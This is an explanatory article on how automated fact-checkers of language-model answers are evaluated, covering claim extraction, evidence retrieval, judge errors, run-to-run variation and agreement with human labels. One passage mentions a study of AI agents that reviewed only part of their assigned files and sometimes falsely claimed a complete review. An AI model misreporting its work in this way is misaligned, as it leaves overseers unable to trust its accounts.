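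Most fact-checkers' verdicts are negative, as we would expect if they look for claims that sound wrong. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes' rated a claim True or Mostly True. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) calculated the share for 39 organisations from a database of about 116,000 verdicts in English. They found that 8 percent were "true", or 11 percent with Mostly True included. The share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. The main exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and gave "true" verdicts about 74 percent of the time.

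Wack and Warren's main study covers claims that readers doubt. On the social network X, users can reply to a post and ask Grok, an AI assistant, whether it is true. The researchers took a 10 percent random sample of these requests from January and February 2026, 47,899 in all. They excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, leaving 29,294. A Claude model then sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true.

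This figure isn't quite comparable with the 8 percent for professionals, whose total includes partly true and misleading claims. With its mixed and declined answers also in the total, Grok judged 40.0 percent of the posts true, which is still five times the professional share.

The larger uncertainty is whether Grok was right. Wack and Warren had a model from another company, Perplexity, judge the posts behind 600 requests. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Using its judgements instead of Grok's would put the share judged true at 50.2 percent. This makes it unlikely that Grok was just affirming whatever users asked about, though two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes. Claude classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and leaving these out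 raises the share judged true slightly, to 53.2 percent. Deleted posts are missing from the data, which could bias the result if people delete false posts more often than true ones. The study also covers only one assistant on one platform for two months.

Doubt alone doesn't seem to produce a set of claims that is nine-tenths false, even with a generous allowance for error. Wack and Warren do not establish the cause, but FactCheck.org's habit of dropping claims that turn out to be true is probably part of it.

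### How the share of false claims changes a verdict's meaning

A verifier that performs well on fact-checkers' claims can perform badly on a model's answers even if its own error rates stay the same. Let *s* be the share of false claims that it catches, *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all claims that are false. The proportion of its flags that are right is

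$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the verifier catches 90 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims from each of three sources: a collection like the professionals' (counting every claim not rated true as false), a collection like the posts that users ask Grok about, and the output of a mostly accurate model.

| | 92% false | 50% false | 4% false |
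|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 828 | 450 | 36 |
| True claims flagged | 8 | 50 | 96 |
| Flags that are right | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| Unflagged claims that are true | 44% | 90% | 99.5% |

Nearly three in four of the verifier's flags on the model's output are wrong, but an unflagged claim is almost certainly true. The verifier would report an error rate of 13.2 percent for a model whose real rate is 4 percent. If the developer halved the model's errors, the reported rate would fall only to 11.6 percent.

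For 90 percent of its flags on this output to be right, the verifier could wrongly flag only about 0.4 percent of true claims. Tests on fact-checked claims are poorly suited to showing whether it stays under that limit. If 8 percent of the claims in a 1,000-claim test set are true, the set has only 80 true claims. If the verifier wrongly flags eight of those, its real error rate on true claims could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 percent because of sampling error alone.

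OpenAI's grader must be better than the one in the table. It flagged errors in 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 4.5 percent of the true ones. But if it wrongly flagged 2 percent of true claims and caught 90 percent of the real errors, 43 percent of its flags would have been mistaken, and the model's real error rate would have been 2.8 percent.

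These calculations assume that *s* and *f* stay fixed when the claims change, which may not be true. A viral rumour often has a published debunking that a search will find, whereas a wrong date in an obscure biography usually does not.

### How programs pick claims from an answer

When the text comes from a model, a program usually selects the claims to check. Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft built one called Claimify. It splits an answer into sentences and uses a language model to discard those with nothing verifiable in them and remove opinion from the rest. The model then looks for ambiguity, and if the surrounding text doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It rewrites the remaining sentences as standalone claims. A good extractor should turn "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into one claim about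 the stars and another about the stripes, and leave out "iconic".

People can disagree about what counts as a factual claim. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 in a first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

SAFE extracted at least one claim from more than 93 percent of the sentences that the annotators had labeled as containing none. VeriScore, another extractor, hardly ever did this, but it captured only 56 percent of the verifiable details, compared with 88 percent for Claimify. A mistake in a detail that the extractor leaves out doesn't lower the model's measured factual precision.

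Other measurements range from excellent to mediocre, depending mostly on how complicated the text is. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers, some of them biographies. All but one were faithful to the answer, and only three claims were missing. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports more errors with medical answers. Of 50 sets of claims, 12 split a single fact into redundant pieces, eight ran several facts together, and three contained a claim that the answer didn't make. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which examines the summaries above Google's search results, 15 of 100 summaries yielded at least one wrong claim, and facts were left out more often.

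The list of claims also changes between runs. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two runs on the same answers produced identical lists less than half the time. In the same study, counting only claims relevant to the question lowered factual precision for methods that produce long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of more general prompts. Long answers apparently contain many true but irrelevant statements, which raise the score without helping the user.

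When an answer is very long, a program has to choose which claims to check, much as a journalist does. *DeepFact* (2026) deals with research reports written by AI agents, which can contain hundreds of checkable statements. Some take an expert hours to resolve, so checking them all is impractical. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) is instructed to concentrate on core claims, especially those with numbers, dates, events or people, rather than verify every sentence. This is a sensible use of effort, but the checker may skip a report's weakest statement if it is a causal explanation with no number in it.

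### What splitting a sentence removes

Extraction can also change what a claim means. In an example from *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an answer said the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50 percent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim without the condition. Four annotators reviewed 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers and found 12.7 percent incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. The extracted claims also missed an average of 1.24 temporal or causal links between facts in each answer.

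A hedge can disappear in the same way. If "the bridge probably opened in 1932" becomes "the bridge opened in 1932", the verifier will judge a more confident statement than the model made. This may distort a check on accuracy only slightly, but it matters more for a check on honesty, because an honest speaker uses "probably" to show how sure they are.

Keeping all the context creates a different problem. In *TriQua* (2026), Liu, Thoma and Rettinger discuss the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If only the year is wrong, the whole sentence counts as wrong. But if the sentence is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it loses its date and scope, and a verifier may compare it with a figure that includes the overseas departments. They therefore attach the date and scope to the main claim as separate labels and score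 each one. The choice of method also changes the number of claims to score. From the same 200 answers, one older extractor produced 5,198 claims and another produced 10,686.

Splitting a claim before checking it isn't always worthwhile. The same researchers tested short claims with the evidence already supplied. With one model as verifier, checking each claim whole scored 86.2 on F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken verdicts, while three methods that split the claim first scored 81.1 to 85.9. The gap was wider with a smaller model. Splitting might still help when the verifier has to search for evidence.

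Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often lost context changes a verdict. In one of their examples, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulations. An extractor might leave out the topic and produce "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier could then find that Smith opposes regulating AI and reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct. The researchers wrote a second version of each extracted claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts.

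The verdicts on the short and full versions differed for 11.5 to 13.5 percent of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. For 4 to 6 percent of claims, the short version failed and the full version passed, as with John Smith. In the other disagreements, the short version passed and the full version failed, so lost context had hidden a possible error. Some of these differences may be noise, because each version had its own search. But if a model gets only 4 percent of its claims wrong, false flags from lost context could be about as common as real errors.

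Human fact-checkers settle what a claim means before they check it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works in *SoK* and found this step largely missing from automated systems. These systems replace pronouns such as "he" with names, but they do not specify the period, population or measure that would make a vague claim checkable. There is also no agreed test of whether a rewritten claim is faithful to the original.

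### True claims that mislead

Suppose the model that sells used cars tells a buyer that a car has had one owner and has new tyres. Both claims are true, so the answer scores two out of two. The model has also read that the car was in a serious crash, but doesn't mention it. Better extraction would not catch this omission, because the extractor only processes the model's answer.

A faithfulness check can miss large omissions in medical summaries. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that condenses psychiatric records. A model judge gave all 52 test summaries the top grade for faithfulness and found only five distorted claims among them. A separate comparison showed that the summaries left out about half of the medical concepts in the source. Summaries have to omit things, so half may not be too much, but the faithfulness grade would have been the same if they had left out a suicide attempt.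 *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this weakness in model judges of clinical notes "omission blindness".

Previews of news articles can also be factually correct but mislead by leaving out something crucial (*What's Left Unsaid?*, 2026). In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw a claim and its context could often tell how readers would take a message and what its author intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on missing information.

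The order of true statements can mislead too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, illustrate this with a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the outing is mentioned first, it seems to have provoked the violence. They had a model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a different order. They then measured how often a checking method scored the correct summary above a shuffled one, where guessing would give 50 percent. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, got 50.5 percent using GPT-4o-mini. The same model got 64.2 percent when it judged each summary as a whole.

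Newer models would probably be better at reading the whole text, but a stronger model would not fix a method that ignores the order of events. Strictly speaking, the shuffled summaries contain a falsehood, since they put events in the wrong order. An extractor could include claims about the order of events. Zheng and colleagues' method, which checks order as well as facts, beat the older fact-by-fact methods by more than 8 points.

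Detecting omissions requires a list of what the answer should have contained. SAFE uses a crude substitute, a target number of facts, which at least stops a model from earning a top score with one safe sentence. *VeriFact* instead collected answers to the same question from four leading models, kept the facts that its verifier supported, and counted how many appeared in the answer under test. This can expose a gap in an answer about history or medicine, but it counts every fact equally, and the list contains only facts that the other models mentioned. It would not help the car buyer, because none of the other models had access to the repair record.

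## How a verifier finds evidence and reaches a verdict

After a program has extracted a claim, the verifier has to find evidence about it and decide what the evidence shows. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) describes one such system step by step and traces where it went wrong. In one test, the system checked the false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to national prosperity. It found a sentence that refutes the claim but still failed to reject it.

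### From claim to verdict

The verifier first writes a search query, which in the simplest version is the claim itself. It then searches a fixed collection of passages, called a store, in two ways. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. A dense search uses a neural network to turn the claim and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks passages by how similar their lists are to the claim's. This lets it find passages that make the same point in different words.

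To merge the two rankings, the system gives each passage *d* the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{L} \frac{1}{60 + r_L(d)}$$

where r_L(d) is the passage's position in ranking *L*, counting from zero. A passage at the top of one ranking and missing from the other scores 1/60, or about 0.017. A passage at position 20 in both scores 2/80, or 0.025, so the formula favours passages that both searches found. Up to 40 candidates go to a second model, the reranker, which compares each one with the claim and sorts them again.

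The judge, the language model that chooses the verdict, receives at most eight passages, so it does not receive a decisive passage that comes ninth. Each passage can have up to 2,400 characters, and the whole packet can have up to 16,000.

The judge returns a verdict, a label (such as supporting or refuting) and a confidence for each passage, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification. The packet for the Labor Day claim included a sentence saying the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The judge labelled this sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its justification that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported".

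A program then applies four rules to the reply. A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage with the matching label and a confidence of 0.6 or more. A supported verdict also requires the judge to report that the evidence covers the claim. The verdict must be conflicting evidence if, and only if, some passages support the claim and others refute it. Finally, if the claim reports what someone said, the program calls the model again to check whether the passages establish who said it, what they said and when.

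The system changes any verdict that breaks a rule to "not enough evidence". The Labor Day verdict broke the first rule because no passage supported the claim, so the system reported that it lacked evidence even though the evidence was in the packet. A developer who saw only this final answer might well have tried to improve the search.

### From Wikipedia to search agents

Early verifiers were simpler. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) retrieves passages from Wikipedia, gives them to a language model with the atomic claim, and asks "True or False?" The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether Wikipedia supports a given claim, that all claims are equally important, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies because biographies roughly meet these assumptions, and they warn against using it for debatable claims.

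Retrieval brought ChatGPT's estimate much closer to that of human annotators. The annotators found that Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1 percent when it judged the claims from memory and 47.6 percent when it was given Wikipedia passages. For each model tested, the best version of the method came within two points of the human figure, but this overstates its accuracy on individual claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Labelling InstructGPT's claims at random would have given 50 percent, only 7.5 points off.

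SAFE searched the web with Google, which made it usable for topics that Wikipedia covers poorly. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and drop irrelevant ones. Its developers used GPT-3.5 as the language model, according to *HalluLens* (2025). The change of source may have mattered less than expected. *FactAlign* (2024) reports that when a version of SAFE used Wikipedia instead of Google, its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93 and 0.82. The two versions could still disagree about which claims were supported, because these correlations compare only totals.

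*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. To see what such results can establish, the researchers had people label 320 claims using the same kind of evidence. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 3 percent and were inconclusive for the other 42 percent, usually because the claim was too vague or no result mentioned some part of it. Because contradictions were so rare, *VERISCORE* merges them with the inconclusive cases into a single label, "unsupported".

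In that sample, about 94 percent of the claims that would count as unsupported were ones the search had neither confirmed nor refuted. A model can therefore get a low VeriScore for false claims or for true claims that are hard to confirm from search snippets. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but "unsupported" would still cover both kinds of claim.

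Newer verifiers are often search agents, which can search again if the first results don't settle the claim. The model in *DailyReport* (2026) receives the claim, a list of questions to answer and a record of earlier searches, then chooses between "search" and "answer". Repeated searching can help when a claim depends on several facts. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". A verifier may need one passage showing that Mira founded Acme, another that she was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is in France. The third passage has almost no words in common with the claim, so a single search could easily miss it.

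The agent in *DeepFact* first reads the whole research report that contains the claim. It runs several broad searches, summarises the documents it finds, and then searches each document for details the summary left out. It repeats these steps until it has enough evidence or exhausts its budget. On the study's own benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. Agents also proposed changes to that benchmark's labels, which may have favoured systems of this kind.

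A verifier doesn't always need to search more. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to group claims about the same subject, so that one search can serve several, and to search only when its confidence is low. The paper compares this model with older systems, including FIRE, which searches repeatedly for each claim, and *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore. The right-hand column below gives the share of unsupported claims in a human-labeled test set that each verifier passed as supported.

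| Verifier | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 36% |

The verifiers in this comparison differ in both search method and underlying model, so it doesn't show that Claude's memory is better than a Google search. The comparison could also score only claims worded similarly to a human-labelled one, and relatively few of FActScore's and FIRE's claims were. Even the best verifiers passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. The earlier calculation, in which most flags on an accurate model's output were wrong, assumed a verifier that catches 90 percent of false claims, whereas EAVer caught 64 percent of the unsupported claims here.

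Several verifiers, including EAVer, use the model's confidence to decide whether to search. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) bases this decision partly on whether the model's reasoning stays stable when it assumes the claim is true and when it assumes the claim is false. Relying on confidence reduces the number of searches, but a verifier that is confidently wrong will not look for the page that would correct it.

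### What a verifier knows without searching

Researchers can measure how much a verifier relies on memory by withholding the evidence, as they have done with AVeriTeC, a widely used benchmark by Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023). It contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had checked. For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web pages, and chose one of four verdicts. Their agreement on the verdicts was moderately high (kappa = 0.62). The benchmark also supplies about 1,000 web articles per claim, so researchers can test a verifier without the live web.

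*ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results for 500 of these claims. GPT-4o got 53.2 percent right with no evidence, while InFact, a fact-checking system built on GPT-4o, got 72.4 percent. We would expect this difference if evidence helps.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same prompt with different evidence. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about the climate.

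| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Three passages from a keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search when the model requested one | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' own evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The samples are small. On AVeriTeC, Claude got 51 verdicts right with no evidence and 55 with the annotators' evidence, a difference that chance could easily produce. With the retrieved passages, it got only 24 right. Allowing for sampling error alone, that score could range from about 27 to 50 percent, which is still far below the score with no evidence.

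The retriever was also weak. It matched words without regard to meaning, and in the main part of the study its top five results recovered only about 13 percent of AVeriTeC's annotated evidence. The result shows that poor evidence can be worse than none, but it doesn't show how Claude would do with a good search engine. A similar keyword search had mixed effects on Llama 3.1 70B, an older and weaker model. It raised the model's accuracy from 64.0 to 70.8 percent on AVeriTeC but lowered it on ClimateCheck.

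One likely reason for Claude's drop in accuracy is that it based its verdicts on the passages it received. When a verifier must judge a claim from three irrelevant passages, "not enough evidence" is a reasonable answer. The benchmark counts it as an error because the gold label reflects what the annotators found. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from Claude correctly judging that the passages were inadequate.

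The 81 percent is harder to interpret because part of it could come from patterns in the claims. Nearly 60 percent of the labels in AVeriTeC's training data are "refuted", so a verifier could do fairly well by giving every claim that label. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the wording of the claims alone. Its F1, averaged over the four labels so that the most common one doesn't dominate the score, was 37, compared with 23 for random guessing. Claude scored 69 on the same measure without evidence, so such patterns probably explain only a small part of its success.

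Most of the rest must come from the model's knowledge, which may include some of the verdicts themselves. Fact-checkers had published verdicts on all these claims by 2023, and Claude Opus 4.8 was probably trained on many of those articles. The experiment can't distinguish recall of a fact check from a verdict worked out using knowledge of the subject. Testing the model on claims that arose after its training would help distinguish the two.

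This matters because developers mainly need a verifier for claims that nobody has checked yet. Relying on memory also makes the verifier less independent of the model under test. If both models learned the same error from the same web pages, the verifier will support it.

### Errors before and after the evidence is found

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Across four benchmarks, replacing retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence made two Llama models 14 to 22 points more accurate. Pavlíček and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in the first half of their study, where most errors came after the search.

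The experiment used 293 claims from three benchmarks, AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. FEVER's claims derive from Wikipedia, and FEVER 2.0 adds claims designed to be difficult. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a fairly small open model with 9 billion parameters. In the first condition, each evidence store held only evidence that the benchmark's annotators had selected, so almost any search would find it. One search put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

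The system nevertheless answered "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 18 of those 33 cases, including the Labor Day claim, the judge gave a different verdict and a rule overturned it. In the other 15, the judge itself abstained.

The rule about reported statements caused eight of the 18. It looks for reporting words, and it treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a reported statement because it matched "states" as a verb. Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65. The rules have a purpose, since a verdict that can't be traced to a passage is of little use to a reader, but they also introduce errors. In five cases like Labor Day, taking the verdict from the passage labels would have given the right answer. The same contradiction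 between verdict and labels also appeared with eight of the ten models tested as judges.

When the judge itself abstained, it often seemed to require stronger proof than the annotators did. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but the judge didn't count this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated source, but the judge abstained on the grounds that this didn't show whether the event had happened. These explanations are tentative because Claude proposed the categories and no human independently validated them. Professional fact-checkers also differ over how much evidence a verdict needs, so some of these abstentions may reflect a different standard.

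In the second condition, the system had to search the full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for the AVeriTeC claims, 55 million passages from archived web pages. Accuracy fell from 81 to 62 percent on FEVER, from 74 to 57 percent on FEVER 2.0, and from 65 to 36 percent on AVeriTeC. For claims that had evidence, the next table shows what happened to that evidence in each error.

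| What went wrong | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| No usable reply | 4 | 2 |
| Evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With small stores, nine in ten of these errors occurred after the evidence had reached the judge. With the full collections, some of the evidence was missing from the packet in about three quarters of the errors. The two studies are therefore compatible. Usmanova and colleagues kept the judge fixed and varied the evidence, so they measured the effect of poor retrieval. The small stores made retrieval almost perfect, which left mainly errors from the judge and the rules. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would not show which stage had failed, and therefore whether to improve the search or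 the judge and rules.

The counts are approximate. For AVeriTeC's full collections, the researchers could check only whether the system had retrieved something from each page that the annotators cited, but the decisive sentence might have been elsewhere on the page. The small stores contained the annotators' answers, written with the verdict in mind, instead of the original web pages. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude the same kind of text, so 87.3 percent probably overstates what a perfect search of the raw web would achieve.

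In the Wikipedia test, when the system searched the full collection instead of small stores, its correct verdicts on claims labelled "not enough evidence" fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. On claims that had evidence, it gave 101 correct verdicts out of 128 in both conditions. The small stores often held nothing about the subject, which made abstaining easy. In the full collection, the system found related pages, and the judge usually declared the claim supported or refuted. Nobody checked whether those verdicts were justified, so some of the labels may be wrong.

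Searching more didn't recover the loss. An agent that could choose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. It scored 54.2 percent on 714 further Wikipedia claims, compared with 55.7 percent for a single search, a difference within the margin of error. A larger model might plan its searches better, as the result in *DeepFact* suggests. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing their system, so the exact figures may not carry over to new claims.

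### Whether the verdict depends on the cited evidence

A verifier can also reach the right verdict without all the evidence the annotators used. For 60 AVeriTeC claims, the full collection lacked at least one page the annotators had relied on, yet the system judged 23 of those claims correctly. It may have found other good sources or drawn on information from its training.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this directly. They gave a verifier a claim and a set of sentences, and asked it for a verdict and the sentences it relied on. Then they deleted those sentences and asked again. A verifier that depends on its evidence should now answer "not enough evidence", so its accuracy against the original label should fall to about zero.

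On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56 percent of its original accuracy after the first deletion, GPT-4o-mini kept 45 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25 percent. Some of this remaining accuracy is legitimate, because the sentences that were left may also have settled the claim. But after four rounds of deletion, Llama still kept 32 percent and GPT-4o-mini 22 percent. The verifier sometimes cited an irrelevant or nonexistent sentence.

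Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse. Training on claims with their evidence raised Llama's accuracy from 83 to 96 percent, but the model kept 89 percent of that accuracy when its cited sentences were removed. The training had not penalised it for giving the same verdict without evidence. When Deng and colleagues added examples with the evidence removed and "not enough evidence" as the right answer, accuracy was still 96 percent, and the model kept only 1 percent of it without the cited sentences. On a set of climate claims, however, this version was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the version with ordinary fine-tuning. Relying on memory can improve a verifier's score, so a developer who selects for accuracy alone may end up with a verifier whose verdicts depend little on the evidence it cites.

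These are small or older models, and stronger ones may behave differently. The human fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed did something similar, writing their arguments after reaching a verdict.

### The same claim, judged twice

A verifier may also return a different verdict when it judges the same claim again. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same system twice with no deliberate randomness in their model. With the small stores, the judge received the same input in both runs for all 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20 of them (7 percent). With the full collections, the input was identical for all but one claim, and 32 verdicts changed (11 percent).

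With the full collections, the first run got 151 claims right and the second got 152. Ten verdicts went from right to wrong and eleven from wrong to right, changes that a developer comparing average scores would have missed. The cause is unclear. Some other pairs of runs matched perfectly, and keeping one copy of the model loaded throughout removed most of the variation, so the server software may have been partly responsible.

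Two studies of tasks other than fact-checking suggest that larger models' verdicts also vary when they judge the same item more than once. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records of AI agents that had reviewed only part of the files assigned to them, and judged whether each agent had admitted it. It read each record eight times and reached the same verdict every time for 91 percent of them. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had falsely claimed a complete review or merely failed to mention the gap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model graded 82 items twice against a list of criteria and gave the same result both times for 71.

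All these tests kept the evidence fixed or nearly fixed. A verifier that searches the live web can also find different pages each time, and the program that extracts the claims may produce a different list. Full runs on the same answer should therefore vary more than the runs in these tests did.

Some researchers now routinely repeat each judgement. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) runs every claim three times and reports how often all three verdicts match. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses repetition to separate claims "known" to a model from "unknown" ones, based on whether the model judges them consistently before it sees any evidence. Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

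## Testing a verifier against people who disagree

Researchers look for a verifier's systematic errors by comparing its verdicts with gold labels. But the people who supply those labels also make mistakes and disagree with one another. As a result, researchers sometimes count a correct verdict as an error because the label is wrong, or count a wrong verdict as correct because the labeller made the same mistake.

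### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every claim is either true or false. The human label is right with probability *h*, and the verifier's verdict is right with probability *v*. The two agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, so that a human mistake on a claim makes a verifier mistake neither more nor less likely, then

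$$\text{agreement} = hv + (1-h)(1-v)$$

Solving for the verifier's accuracy gives

$$v = \frac{\text{agreement} + h - 1}{2h - 1}$$

If a verifier agrees with the human labels 75 percent of the time, its accuracy depends on how often the humans are right. If they are right 90 percent of the time, the verifier's accuracy is 0.65 / 0.80, or 81 percent. If they are right only 80 percent of the time, it is 0.55 / 0.60, or 92 percent. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the humans or the verifier are more accurate. The formula is symmetric, so humans who are right 92 percent of the time and a verifier that is right 80 percent of the time would also agree 75 percent of the time.

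A second set of human labels helps readers choose between these possibilities. If people make independent mistakes, two of them will agree on 82 percent of claims when each is right 90 percent of the time, but on 68 percent when each is right 80 percent of the time. Readers can therefore estimate *h* if a study reports how often its human judges agreed.

The verifier's real accuracy depends on how many human mistakes it repeats. When the human label is wrong, the verifier is marked wrong if it answers correctly and right if it repeats the mistake. If it repeats exactly half of the human mistakes, these effects cancel and its real accuracy equals the agreement rate. The table shows its real accuracy when agreement is 75 percent.

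| Human mistakes the verifier repeats | Humans 90% right | Humans 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 95% |
| As many as independence predicts | 81% | 92% |
| Half | 75% | 75% |
| All | 65% | 55% |

A verifier and a human can share a mistake because they read the same faulty web page, or simply because some claims are harder than others. Suppose both are always right about the easy half of the claims. On the hard half, the human is right 60 percent of the time and the verifier does no better than a coin toss. The human's overall accuracy is 80 percent and agreement is 75 percent, as before, but the verifier's accuracy is 75 percent instead of 92 percent.

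### OpenAI's grader and SAFE

The 75 percent in these examples is the figure OpenAI reported in August 2025 for the grader behind its ChatGPT error rates. OpenAI did not say how often its human judges agreed with one another, how many claims they judged or who they were, so we can't tell which column or row of the table applies. The judges also assessed only claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison leaves out any false statement the grader failed to list.

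OpenAI bases its case for the grader on its inspection of the disagreements, which found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. But a grader can find more errors and still be right less often. Suppose there are 25 disagreements. In 20 of them only the grader flags the claim, and it is right about 8. In the other 5 only the people flag it, and they are right about 4. In these disagreements, the grader has found twice as many errors as the people, but the people are right in 16 of the 25 cases, because the grader also wrongly flagged 12 claims. OpenAI's actual result may be much better, but it did not publish the counts.

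OpenAI later changed its test, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) both measure factual errors on conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. Neither card's section on this test reports how often the grader agreed with human judges. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that this choice of conversations should give any new model a small edge, because an older model is known to have failed on them.

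OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that the judge for a separate measure of invented facts has relatively low precision, so a larger share of its flags are wrong. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing users' identifying details was causing some false flags in this category.

In 2024, SAFE's developers at Google DeepMind compared its verdicts on about 16,000 claims with crowdsourced labels that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore. The verdicts matched 72 percent of the labels. The developers then judged 100 of the disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19.

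This is fairly strong evidence that SAFE's labels were better than the annotators'. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements can show which is more accurate. They disagreed on 28 percent of the claims, and SAFE's accuracy on those was 57 points higher, which makes it about 16 points more accurate overall. SAFE's actual accuracy is less certain because it also depends on how many of the agreed labels were right. It would be about 93 percent if all of them were, but about 86 percent if one in ten was wrong.

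The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the annotators. They had judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, while the developers used the whole web to decide who was right, so an annotator could answer the original question correctly and still be marked wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to calling SAFE "superhuman", because beating crowd workers does not show that a system can beat expert fact-checkers.

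### Experts who differ about strictness

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) used more experienced judges and published more about the judges' disagreements. Forum AI, which develops evaluations of AI systems, built NewsBench to assess chatbots' answers about politics and current events. Forum AI also wrote the labelling rules and built the automated judge, so it has an interest in the automated judge doing well.

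For the final test of factual accuracy, at least two specialists with fact-checking experience labelled each of about 300 claims from several leading models' answers as true or false. Each specialist saw the question, the full answer and the date it was written, and could look for outside evidence. Under the rules, a claim counted as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, so ambiguous claims and those open to legitimate disagreement counted as true. When the specialists disagreed, a more senior expert chose the final label.

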